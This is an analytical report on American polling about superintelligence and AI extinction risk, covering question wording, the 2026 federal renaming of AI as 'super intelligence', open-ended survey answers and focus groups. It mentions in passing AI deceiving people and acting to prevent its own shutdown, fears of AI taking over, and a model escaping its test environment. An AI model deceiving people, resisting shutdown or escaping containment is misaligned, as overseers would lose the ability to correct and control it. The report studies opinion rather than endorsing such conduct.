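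The survey is weakest on people's reasons. According to the Future of Life Institute, the most popular reasons for not developing advanced AI concerned extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power. But the order means very little, because respondents rated six risks of superhuman AI and between 61% and 66% called each one a good reason not to develop it. Possible extinction scored 66%, but another 23% called it a *bad* reason. Some of them may have thought extinction too far-fetched to count. Others may have misread the double negative in "bad reason not to develop" and meant that extinction would be bad.

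The Future of Life Institute also says that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% opposed superhuman AI or wanted proof of safety first, compared with 49% of low scorers. However, the test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe those two things score higher and also have a reason to worry, so the test partly measures concern. The pattern changed when people rated their own knowledge. Among self-described advanced or expert users, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI, though both groups also supported regulation.

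### The 2026 poll of registered voters

Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligent AI again in late September 2026, and this time published the results itself. It told 1,000 registered voters that the term meant AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and gave scientific research, strategy and persuasion as examples. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

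This definition is much shorter than the one from 2025, and its three examples may have affected the answers. Scientific research sounds useful, but strategy and persuasion are skills that people use to get their way against others, so they may bring loss of control to mind just before a question about it. A definition that listed medicine and teaching might have produced a lower figure than 61%, though only an experiment with both versions could show by how much. The question also specified that companies would be the builders, and the distrust of AI companies that other polls found that autumn may have added to the 58%. Someone could oppose OpenAI building superintelligence but accept a public laboratory doing so.

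Mousicos suggests that such fears could affect the midterm elections, but opposition alone doesn't show how much an issue weighs in people's votes.

### Asking about tasks instead

A pollster can avoid the disputed terms by asking when AI will be able to do particular things. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in an August 2026 survey of its own staff and the American public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

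The question was one of eight about tasks, the simplest of which was writing everyday emails. For each task, people estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for the job. Jung-hwan Park's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, while 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. The public could choose "don't know", whereas staff could only answer or skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. If the Nobel question was typical, the 39% equals 31% to 34% of all adults surveyed.

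None of this comes close to explaining the 52-point gap. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today, so they disagree about how fast it will improve. Sacher and colleagues chose Anthropic's staff because these employees build and use the most advanced systems every day. That may make them better judges, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and employees have a financial interest in its success. The share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September.

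Even concrete questions can mean different things to different people. Employed adults said, on average, that AI could cover 28% of their own working time by 2030, while Anthropic's staff said 75%. A roofer and a programmer could hold the same view of AI's future and still answer 5% and 80%, because they have different jobs. The Nobel question is the better measure of disagreement about AI itself, because the answer doesn't depend on the respondent's job.

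### One respondent, three answers

The table sets out what respondents in each survey were judging.

| Survey | Sample | System in question | Main answer | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2,000 US adults | "AI", "robots" or both | 82% agreed that it requires careful management | Academic researchers |
| Jones and Skiena | Nearly 500 US adults in 2021 and again in 2023 | AGI: "able to perform any intellectual task a human is capable of" | Weakly in favour of building it | Stony Brook University researchers |
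| AI Policy Institute, reported by PC Gamer | 1,118 US voters, 2023 | Superintelligence | 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent it | AI Policy Institute |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 2025 | Expert-level AI: as good as skilled experts at many tasks | 17% never; 40% only after proof of safety and control | Future of Life Institute |
| Future of Life Institute | The same 2,000 adults | Superhuman AI: far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | 30% never; 34% only after proof of safety and control | Future of Life Institute |
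| Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters, 2026 | AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose companies building it | Bryson Gillette |
| Sacher and colleagues | 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff, 2026 | AI that can make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% of adults and 91% of staff expect it by 2030 | Anthropic |

Ruth, a hypothetical nurse, has a settled opinion that very capable AI would be worth having, but that nobody should build it until someone has shown that people can control it.

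Jones and Skiena ask Ruth whether anyone should build a computer that can do any intellectual task a human can. Their question doesn't say who would build it, or when. She thinks of her patients and leans towards yes. The Future of Life Institute then asks her about superhuman AI. One of the answers it offers is that such AI should be developed only after it is proven safe and controllable. That matches her opinion, so she picks it, and the institute counts her among the 64% who reject the current path. Bryson Gillette asks whether she supports or opposes companies building superintelligent AI. As far as she knows, nobody has shown that people could control it, so she says she is opposed.

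Ruth's opinion hasn't changed, but her answers have gone from supporting AGI to wanting conditions on superhuman AI to opposing superintelligence. The questions differed in how capable the machine was, who would build it, and whether she could attach a condition to her answer.

The same thing could happen across a whole population. In the 2025 survey, 30% wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI and 34% wanted proof of safety first. Suppose opinion stayed the same for a year, and a pollster then asked everyone the 2026 question, which had no "after proof of safety" answer. Everyone in the 30% would say "oppose". If nobody outside these two groups was opposed, about 82% of those who had wanted proof first would also have to say "oppose" to reach the 58% that Bryson Gillette found. That seems plausible if they think the proof doesn't exist yet. The two samples and definitions differ, so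 the close fit may be luck, but the difference between 30% and 58% isn't enough to conclude that opposition to superintelligence nearly doubled in a year.

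## The US government's decision to call AI "super intelligence"

In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". AI researchers already used "superintelligence" for hypothetical machines far more capable than people. The overlap is a problem for pollsters, and defining the term carefully may not fully solve it.

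### From a complaint to an executive order

Trump disliked the name "artificial intelligence" long before he replaced it. In July 2025, at the launch of his administration's AI Action Plan, he said he couldn't stand it and called the technology "pure genius". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, recalls taking this for an improvised remark. But Trump raised the subject again in December 2025, suggesting the name "supreme intelligence" while signing an order against state AI laws.

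On 19 September 2026, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose among "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. Some religious followers objected that "God is the only Supreme Intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026). The next day he removed "supreme" and started a new vote between the other two.

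On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all US documents would now say "super intelligence", a name that had been on neither ballot. "Let's see if I have any power," he added. A State Department official then told American diplomats to change every reference in their documents and positions to match. Trump seems to have consulted his followers about the new name only after the speech. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then offered them "super" or "superior", and that "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

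Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September. Agencies must use the term "super intelligence" in correspondence, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows, and must "not acknowledge" the old term. They can leave existing regulations, contracts and grants unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order sets no deadline for the switch.

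For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". Both terms cover any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set, including the software that recommends films on Netflix. Dickey describes the immediate change as linguistic in *AI by any other name?*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

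### The stated reason and the reported motive

Trump's official reason for the new name is accuracy. According to the order, today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use, and "super intelligence" better captures their promise. Trump also told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "fake", as Schwartz (2026) reports in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*.

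The complaint about "artificial" has some merit, because the word can mean either "made by people", as in artificial light, or "fake", as in artificial flowers. John McCarthy, who used the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, presumably meant only the first. If many people now hear the second, the name misleads them.

"Super" is harder to defend as a description of everything the order covers. Even the public, which mostly sees the better-known systems, thinks AI is better than people at some tasks but not others. In a July 2026 poll of 1,110 adult citizens, reported in YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), 44% said AI was better than humans at answering factual questions and 18% said it was worse. On questions that need creativity, 25% said it was better and 37% said it was worse.

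Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, defends the name more modestly. He told Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that the industry is moving from specialised algorithms to more versatile systems and that the name "acknowledges the direction" of that change. This works as a forecast, and the meanings of names do change, as with "AGI", which no longer covers the physical tasks it once included. But a name based on where a technology is heading will not accurately describe most of the products that carry it today.

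Journalists have reported a different motive. Lawler (2026) writes in the Axios article *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley fear the public backlash against AI and data centres will hamper development. He describes the new label as part of a wider effort to change how people talk about AI. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), likewise called the order an attempt to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development".

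Lawler quotes nobody in the administration giving this reason, so it remains a reporter's interpretation, though a plausible one. Trump came close to it himself when he said that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax, which is a worry about reputation as much as accuracy. But his complaint in July 2025 suggests that he sincerely dislikes the word, and the backlash may better explain why he acted on that dislike in September 2026. Hendrix suggests another motive, a wish to look dominant, and cites Trump's remark that "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins."

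### Who uses the new name

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, adopted the name most enthusiastically. He used it repeatedly at the White House on the day of the order, and when he slipped and said "AI" he corrected himself, saying "I am going to get good at this." He has also begun to call data centres "super intelligence factories". The reputational motive is easier to believe here, because opposition to data centres threatens his customers' growth. It is doubtful whether the phrase can help, because opponents of local data centres mostly told Quinnipiac University that they were worried about electricity costs and water, and factories also use electricity and water.

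Other executives followed. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. The day after the order, Michael Dell titled a product announcement "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence". Mark Zuckerberg used the term on an earnings call, but this is weaker evidence of Trump's influence because Meta had long used "superintelligence" in its own branding.

In private, companies were more reserved. Some told Lawler that they would say "SI" when meeting the president or working with the federal government, and others didn't expect the name to spread beyond those settings. One person compared it to the "Gulf of America", Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico, which many but not all oil executives adopted. On the day of the order, the heads of six AI and chip companies, or their deputies, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". In *Trump signs executive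 order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, Compton (2026) treats that accord as separate from the renaming, so signing it doesn't show that a company prefers the term.

Federal agencies have adopted the new name unevenly. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running log of the change, records that on 2 October the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used "super intelligence". By 29 October the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". In its fact sheet, the White House applied the new name retroactively, calling a March 2026 policy framework the "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework". The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

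Many people outside the executive branch have refused to adopt the new term. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Fox News and The Wall Street Journal also kept the old term, to Trump's annoyance. He has called people who use the old term "the enemy", and claimed in late November that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the new term mandatory. EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) points out that the order binds only federal agencies and that a different commission oversees broadcasters.

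### What the votes and polls measured

The more than 50,000 votes in Trump's poll are weak evidence of what Americans think, because they came from people who follow him on his own platform, saw the post and cared enough to vote. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, but that margin doesn't apply to these voters, and another million votes from the same source wouldn't have helped. YouGov also relies on volunteers, but it chooses which members of its panel to interview, and they didn't join because they admire the person asking.

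The choice of answers was just as limiting, since followers could pick "super" or "superior" but apparently not "artificial". Someone who thought the exercise pointless could only abstain or choose the less bad option. Most of the voters could therefore have preferred the old name, despite the 65% result.

The votes also differed from a focus group, where a moderator would have asked people what "supreme" brought to mind. Trump had to guess why the option did poorly, and he blamed "its relationship to the Supreme Court", which had ruled against some of his plans. His religious followers had given a quite different explanation in their replies. Neither explanation may be right for most of the people who voted, since those who write angry replies are seldom typical. A few sessions with a dozen people each would probably have settled whether the word put people off because they associated it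 with God, the court or something else.

Americans preferred the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" by 53% to 9% in a YouGov poll from the week of the order, Lawler reports. The remaining 38% must have given some other answer or none. Lawler doesn't report the sample size, but even with only 500 respondents, the margin of error on that 44-point gap would be about 6 points before weighting.

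Respondents had also known the old name for years, and had heard the new one used for ordinary AI for about a week. Some of the 53% may have chosen the familiar name, and others may have been rejecting Trump, whose approval rating on AI was 30% in polling that CNN analyst Harry Enten cited in November. The figure could change as people get used to the new name, and asking the same question again in 2027 would be more informative than the first round was.

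Enten also found that Google searches for "artificial intelligence" outnumbered those for "super intelligence" in all 50 states over the month to late November, according to EconoTimes. Search data have the advantage of recording behaviour, and these data cover a period when the new name had been in the news for weeks. But they measure habit more than opinion. Someone who likes the new name may still search for the old one because it brings up more pages, and some people who searched for "super intelligence" may have wanted to read about the dispute over the name.

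### Whether the name changes anyone's mind

People can dislike a name and still be influenced by it. A diner may think "Chilean sea bass" is a silly name for the Patagonian toothfish and still be more likely to order it under that name. Similarly, a voter could tell YouGov that "artificial intelligence" is the better term and yet feel slightly warmer towards a "super intelligence factory" than towards a data centre. The YouGov poll measured which name people prefer. If the change is meant to improve AI's reputation, the relevant question is whether people who hear the new name think better of the technology than people who hear the old one.

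No pollster or academic seems to have published a randomised test of the two labels, though one would be easy to run. Half of a sample would answer Pew's question about concern and excitement as it stands, and the other half would answer it with "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". With 4,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points before weighting, which is small enough to detect a large effect. The pollster would also need to compare the parties, because a name so closely tied to Trump could attract Republicans and repel Democrats, leaving the average unchanged.

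Lawler expects AI to seem as scary under any other name, and Enten doubts that renaming it will improve opinion. The closest experiment, Zhang and Dafoe's comparison of "AI" with "robots", doesn't show whether they are right, because almost anyone could agree with the statement it tested, whichever label was used. The new name could backfire. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, "superhuman AI" met more opposition than "expert-level AI", though the two descriptions differed in more than the label. Trump said in early December that AI "might be too super" at times. A name that stresses power will not necessarily reassure people who already think the technology is moving too fast.

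### Questions about superintelligence after September 2026

The change is more certain to make research harder. A week before the order, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that the term already meant something else. It now has both meanings, so pollsters can't assume respondents will know which one a question uses.

Suppose 60% of people would oppose building machines far more capable than humans and 40% would oppose today's AI. If everyone understands "superintelligence" in the old sense, 60% will say they are opposed to it. If a quarter of respondents take it to mean today's AI, the result falls to 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55%. A newspaper could then report that opposition to superintelligence had dropped by five points in a year, even though nobody had changed their mind. A question about familiarity or use would instead give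 too high a figure, because people who have never thought about hypothetical machines could truthfully answer that they use "super intelligence" every day.

The confusion could also distort comparisons between the parties. If Republicans hear the new name more often from politicians and commentators they trust, more of them may take "superintelligence" to mean chatbots. A poll might then find Republicans less worried than Democrats about superintelligence only because the two groups pictured different things. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, and the widespread refusal to adopt the name may keep the effect small. YouGov still used "AI" in the November questions on its *Daily results* page, so long-running poll series about AI in general are probably unaffected for now.

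Survey questions about policy are the most vulnerable to this confusion. Around the start of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A respondent who has picked up the federal government's usage could reasonably think Sanders wants to ban ChatGPT. Representative Ted Lieu wants to prevent this kind of misunderstanding in legislation. He expects Congress to use "SI" only for a frontier language model that is near or has reached "the high bar of super intelligence". Under the order's borrowed definition, by contrast, a ban on super intelligence would cover spam filters.

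Pollsters can reduce the confusion by defining the term, as Bryson Gillette did when it asked about superintelligent AI in late September, while the renaming was in the news. Some people will skim the definition and answer based on what they already think the term means, so it would help to ask them afterwards what they had in mind. Spelling helps a little in written surveys, though not in telephone polls, because the industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and the White House writes it as two.

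## What people say about AI and extinction in their own words

Poll questions about superintelligence or human survival introduce the idea before people answer. When researchers ask open-ended questions about AI, few Americans raise it themselves. They mostly talk about losing jobs, not knowing what is true, and forgetting how to think for themselves. Somewhat more people worry that AI will take over or that nobody will control it than mention extinction, but they are still a minority, and their share depends on the question and how researchers categorize the answers.

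### Spoken answers

In spring 2026 the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers to questions about AI from 1,087 US adults, then transcribed them and sorted them into categories. The opening question was neutral: "Broadly speaking, can you say how you feel about artificial intelligence?" The largest group, 33%, was "concerned but mixed". A 52-year-old man in Ohio called AI "scary and intriguing at the same time" and was using it more and more at work. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss, and the damage that misinformation and deepfakes do to the truth.

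Slingshot Strategies gives no figure for extinction or loss of control. It reports only that "a few respondents" said even the people building AI don't seem to be in control of it. If one person in 20 had said this, that would be 54 people, and the firm would probably have used a stronger phrase than "a few". An answer such as "it's going to kill us all" might also have been counted in a general category for negative feelings, where readers couldn't identify it.

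The later questions were open-ended, but Slingshot chose the topics. One quoted an AI executive's prediction that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and 48% responded with fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. The last quoted Elon Musk calling AI a "fundamental existential risk" and a greater danger than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. Most didn't. This result is about trust in Musk, and because the question introduced existential risk, respondents weren't raising it on their own.

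Two questions about war show how much wording can influence even spoken answers. After hearing that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, most of the people who answered leaned against AI in war. When told that AI had helped the military identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, more people supported this use than opposed it. Slingshot attributes the difference to the first question being abstract and the second specific. But people asked the supposedly abstract question also heard that a company had refused on principle, which may have mattered as much. Evan Roth Smith, one of the firm's founders, argues that no multiple-choice question can give real insight into what people feel about AI. Removing the answer options helps, but the wording of the question can still sway people.

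### Reasons for rating the risks high

The best evidence on unprompted worries comes from a probability sample of 5,023 adults that Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed in June 2025. Of these adults, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, and Pew asked 1,515 of them to give their main reason in their own words. The largest share, 27%, mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, mostly the fear that people will become lazy or dependent. Another 18% mentioned the accuracy of information, 17% human control of AI, 11% scams, hacking and other misuse, and 9% job loss. Some gave more than one reason, and 16% gave no answer.

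Human control therefore came up almost twice as often as jobs, which is surprising given how prominent jobs are in the news. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* divides the 17% into "AI taking over" (9%) and "No control over AI" (8%). The combined category includes some fairly ordinary complaints about government. The report's example is a man in his sixties who thinks society will be too slow to regulate a fast-moving technology. He might be worried about rogue machines, but his answer would also fit a worry about online banking fraud.

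The 9% is a better measure of fear of a takeover, although Pew had no separate category for extinction. Pew asked only the 57% of adults who rated the risks high, so the 9% is about 5% of all adults. The true share is probably a little higher, because some people who rated the risks as medium might also have mentioned a takeover if Pew had asked them why.

Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a "notable share" of the open answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. Many Americans are evidently familiar with the idea of AI turning on people. How seriously they take it is harder to tell, because someone might name a film as shorthand for a real fear or as a joke.

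Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on a far larger but much less representative sample of 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, interviewed in December 2025. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers. It asked people what they hoped AI would do for them, and later whether AI could develop in ways that went against their hopes or values. Existential risk came up in 6.7% of interviews, compared with 26.7% for unreliability, 22.3% for jobs and the economy, and 21.9% for loss of human autonomy.

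These categories overlap in meaning. "Existential risk" included AI that nobody can control, and "autonomy" included AI making decisions without oversight, as well as milder complaints such as companies forcing people to use AI. The share who worried about losing control could be from 6.7% to 28.6% (the sum of the two categories), depending on which answers are counted.

Only 6.7% of people raised existential risk, although they could raise as many concerns as they liked and averaged 2.3. The sample may partly explain this, since everyone interviewed had chosen to use Claude, and people who expect AI to kill them are presumably less likely to do that. Still, existential risk came up more often than harm to the environment (4%) or to children and other vulnerable groups (3%). Few people would conclude from the 3% that the public doesn't care whether AI harms children, and it would be just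 as hasty to conclude from the 6.7% that the public doesn't care about existential risk.

### Eleven voters in Georgia

People in a small focus group gave much more dramatic answers. The Swing Voter Project, a collaboration between the research firms Engagious and Sago and the news outlet Axios, holds monthly discussions with people in battleground states who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and Donald Trump in 2024. Sago's *Swing Voters Project, August 2025* (2025) describes a discussion with 11 such voters in Georgia. Ten had used AI, five used ChatGPT at least weekly, and eight called themselves supporters of AI.

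The participants' hopes included a cure for cancer and help with housework. When the moderator turned to worries, one participant said, "It destroys humanity." Another worried that AI would take over the world and kill jobs, and added that "the list is endless." A third feared that it would become "overly sentient." Others mentioned trading bots that could crash the financial markets. The only worry all 11 shared was that AI personas would replace human friends.

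The session shows that some people will bring up the end of humanity without a pollster mentioning it first, and that they may list it alongside job losses. But three remarks among 11 people can't show what share of swing voters fear a takeover. Asking people for their worries invites them to name the worst thing they can think of, and one dramatic answer makes the next one easier. Sago also doesn't attribute the remarks, so all three could have come from the three participants who opposed AI.

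### Comparing AI to something else

Researchers can also ask people for a metaphor for AI instead of an opinion about it. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through the opt-in panel Prolific in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had people complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". After removing answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, they had 11,790 metaphors.

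To sort the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A clustering program then found 50 groups, which covered about 80% of the metaphors. The researchers read these groups and merged related ones until 20 remained. For example, the merged group they called "synthesizer" includes both a chef combining ingredients and someone stringing ideas together. They then added each leftover metaphor to the nearest group if the match was close enough, which raised the share covered to about 90%.

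The most common groups of comparisons were tools and brains, at 10% each, followed by search engines (9%), assistants and robots (8% each) and computers (7%). About 1% of people compared AI to a god, and 0.5% compared it to a thief, usually because of its effect on artists and writers.

None of the 20 groups of metaphors is about the end of humanity, but this is weak evidence that people don't worry about it. The question was about how AI works, not what it might do. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone could sincerely answer that it works like a search engine. Sorting the metaphors mostly by the thing people named also scattered the frightening ones. The Terminator is grouped with other robots, and a "tame wolf", which the participant chose because AI is "really cool but has potential to be dangerous", is grouped with dogs learning tricks.

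Cheng and colleagues also measured how far people described AI as if it were human. For each metaphor, a language model estimated how probable the sentence would be with "he" or "she" in place of "AI", and how probable it would be with "it":

score = log(P(he or she) / P(it))

A metaphor that scores above zero counts as human-like. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". To measure warmth, the researchers calculated whether each metaphor was closer in meaning to a set of warm words or a set of cold ones. They measured competence the same way.

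Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend, an assistant or a robot, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. Yet the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was almost the same in August 2024 (51%) as in summer 2023 (52%). Perhaps people were warming to the chatbot they used while remaining uneasy about AI in society. The warmth measure also misses some warnings. One participant compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but might suddenly bite, and the method scored this as warm.

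The metaphors helped predict whether people trusted AI and were willing to use it. Age, sex, race, the date and how much AI people already used explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised this to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, while people who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more. Some listeners will therefore probably be reassured when a campaigner warns that companies are building a god. But the study found only a correlation between metaphors and attitudes, so hearing a metaphor may not change anyone's trust.

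### The 2023 statement on extinction

Organisations were presenting AI as an extinction risk well before most of these studies. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They called for the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. They were claiming both that AI could cause extinction and that the danger belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war. Musk made a similar comparison in his line about nuclear warheads, which Slingshot read to people three years later.

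Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* cites an earlier survey by the organisation in which 59% of Americans surveyed agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Agreement bias may have inflated the 59% somewhat.

To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new respondents through Prolific in 2023. Respondents said whether they agreed and explained why in their own words. About 31% disagreed. One researcher sorted those 342 explanations by theme, and a colleague then checked the results. An explanation could fall under several themes.

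| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it isn't sentient | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Many people in the largest category objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Another wasn't a fan of AI but didn't think it was nearly as serious as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Others brought up climate change, which the statement hadn't mentioned. Some of these people might well support rules for AI. They disagreed partly because the statement made them rank AI against other risks.

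They may also have read "alongside" in different ways. It could mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same broad class of risks, or only that governments should include it among their priorities, so a person could accept the last reading and still reject the first.

Of the 31% of people who disagreed, only 23.4% said outright that AI wouldn't cause extinction, which is about 7% of everyone surveyed. Rethink Priorities counted only what people wrote, so others may have thought the same without saying so. Still, the 31% doesn't measure how many people thought extinction was impossible.

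The people who said AI wasn't a threat *yet* often thought this settled the matter. One pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take down text messages reliably. AI can do far more now than it could in 2023, so this reason may be less convincing now. The belief that people will always control AI may last longer, because it often rested on the idea that machines can do only what they're programmed to do. One respondent couldn't see why people wouldn't just switch off a dangerous computer.

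Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. The median age was only 30, so the "older" half included people in their early thirties. Rethink Priorities found this pattern while searching the data for differences and recommends checking it in a larger sample.

Rethink Priorities suggests that comparisons with nuclear war might provoke a backlash, but might also help people understand that the warning is about more than lost jobs. Its survey can't show which effect is stronger, because everyone read the same statement, which mentioned pandemics and nuclear war. Showing half the sample a version without those comparisons would have tested this. The researchers also did not code the explanations of people who agreed with the statement, because many just repeated that AI was risky. So it is unclear how many of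 those who agreed were thinking of extinction.

### Why a fear may go unmentioned

The share of people who seem to fear that AI will end humanity depends enormously on how a researcher asks.

| Study | Who answered | What the question asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 1,515 US adults who rated AI's risks high | Their main reason, in their own words | 9% said AI taking over |
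| Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users worldwide | Ways AI could go against their hopes or values | 6.7% raised existential risk |
| Jain | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether AI is likely to drive humanity extinct | 27% said it was |
| Quinnipiac University | US adults | How concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

One explanation is that most of the fear of extinction doesn't exist until a pollster suggests it. Another is that people already have this fear but think of other things first. Psychologists call a thought that comes to mind easily "available", and jobs and privacy are more available than extinction because people deal with them at work and on their phones.

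Job losses offer a way to check how much open questions miss. In recent Pew polls, between 64% and 71% of adults said AI would reduce the number of jobs when asked directly. In open answers, only 9% of those who rated the risks high gave job loss as a reason, or about 5% of all adults. Expecting fewer jobs isn't quite the same as worrying about it, but the gap is still large. People can hold a belief widely and almost never mention it in open answers, so low figures for an AI takeover don't show that people aren't afraid of one.

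These polls suggest that extinction isn't the main fear even for most people who think it is likely. If everyone in Pew's 5% would also have told Jain's pollsters that extinction was likely, they would still make up less than a fifth of the 27% who said so. The rest would probably give some other main reason for seeing AI as risky. This is a rough estimate, because the two samples are a year apart and one covers only registered voters. In Jain's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't place AI among their two most important issues, which is nearly everyone who thought it was likely.

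Asking the same people several questions would better separate fears they already had from opinions they made up on the spot. A researcher could first ask what worries them about AI, then how likely they think extinction is, and then how they imagine it happening. Someone who hadn't mentioned extinction at first but could describe how it might happen probably already feared it, while someone who called it likely but had nothing to add may have formed that opinion only when asked.

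Fear of nuclear war in the 1980s shows that people can believe in a terrible danger and seldom think about it. Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. Around 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. People reported fear and worry when researchers asked how they felt, but most rarely thought about nuclear war. Although 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, most people took no action, not even signing a petition. Fiske found no evidence that they expected their own actions to make a difference.

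The comparison with AI is imperfect because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and people had known for decades what another attack would do. No AI system has caused anything similar, so people who call extinction likely may hold that belief less firmly than the people in Pittsburgh held theirs. Real incidents might make it firmer. The case for safety guardrails that Engagious found compelling in its 2026 dial tests included such an incident. It moved from current problems to an AI model that had escaped its test environment, and then to future dangers.

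## Focus groups in which a definition of AI calmed fears of a takeover

A one-sentence definition of AI can apparently calm people who think AI might take over the world. This finding comes from FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which draws on interviews, surveys and focus groups from 2022 to 2024. The institute is a US nonprofit think tank that advises campaigners on how to present social issues. It welcomed the result because it wants people to think less about a takeover and more about biased software in policing, health care and child welfare. Other researchers have instead tried to make an AI catastrophe more believable.

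### The interviews of 2021

The project began as a partnership with the MacArthur Foundation, a large US charity. Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, asked 11 researchers and advocates what the public ought to understand about AI, then interviewed 25 members of the public for two hours each to learn what they already understood. They focused on predictive algorithms, which use past data to forecast things like where crimes will happen. The experts wanted people to know that these programs can repeat the biases in their data. For example, if police have made more arrests in Black neighbourhoods, a program trained on arrest records will send more police there.

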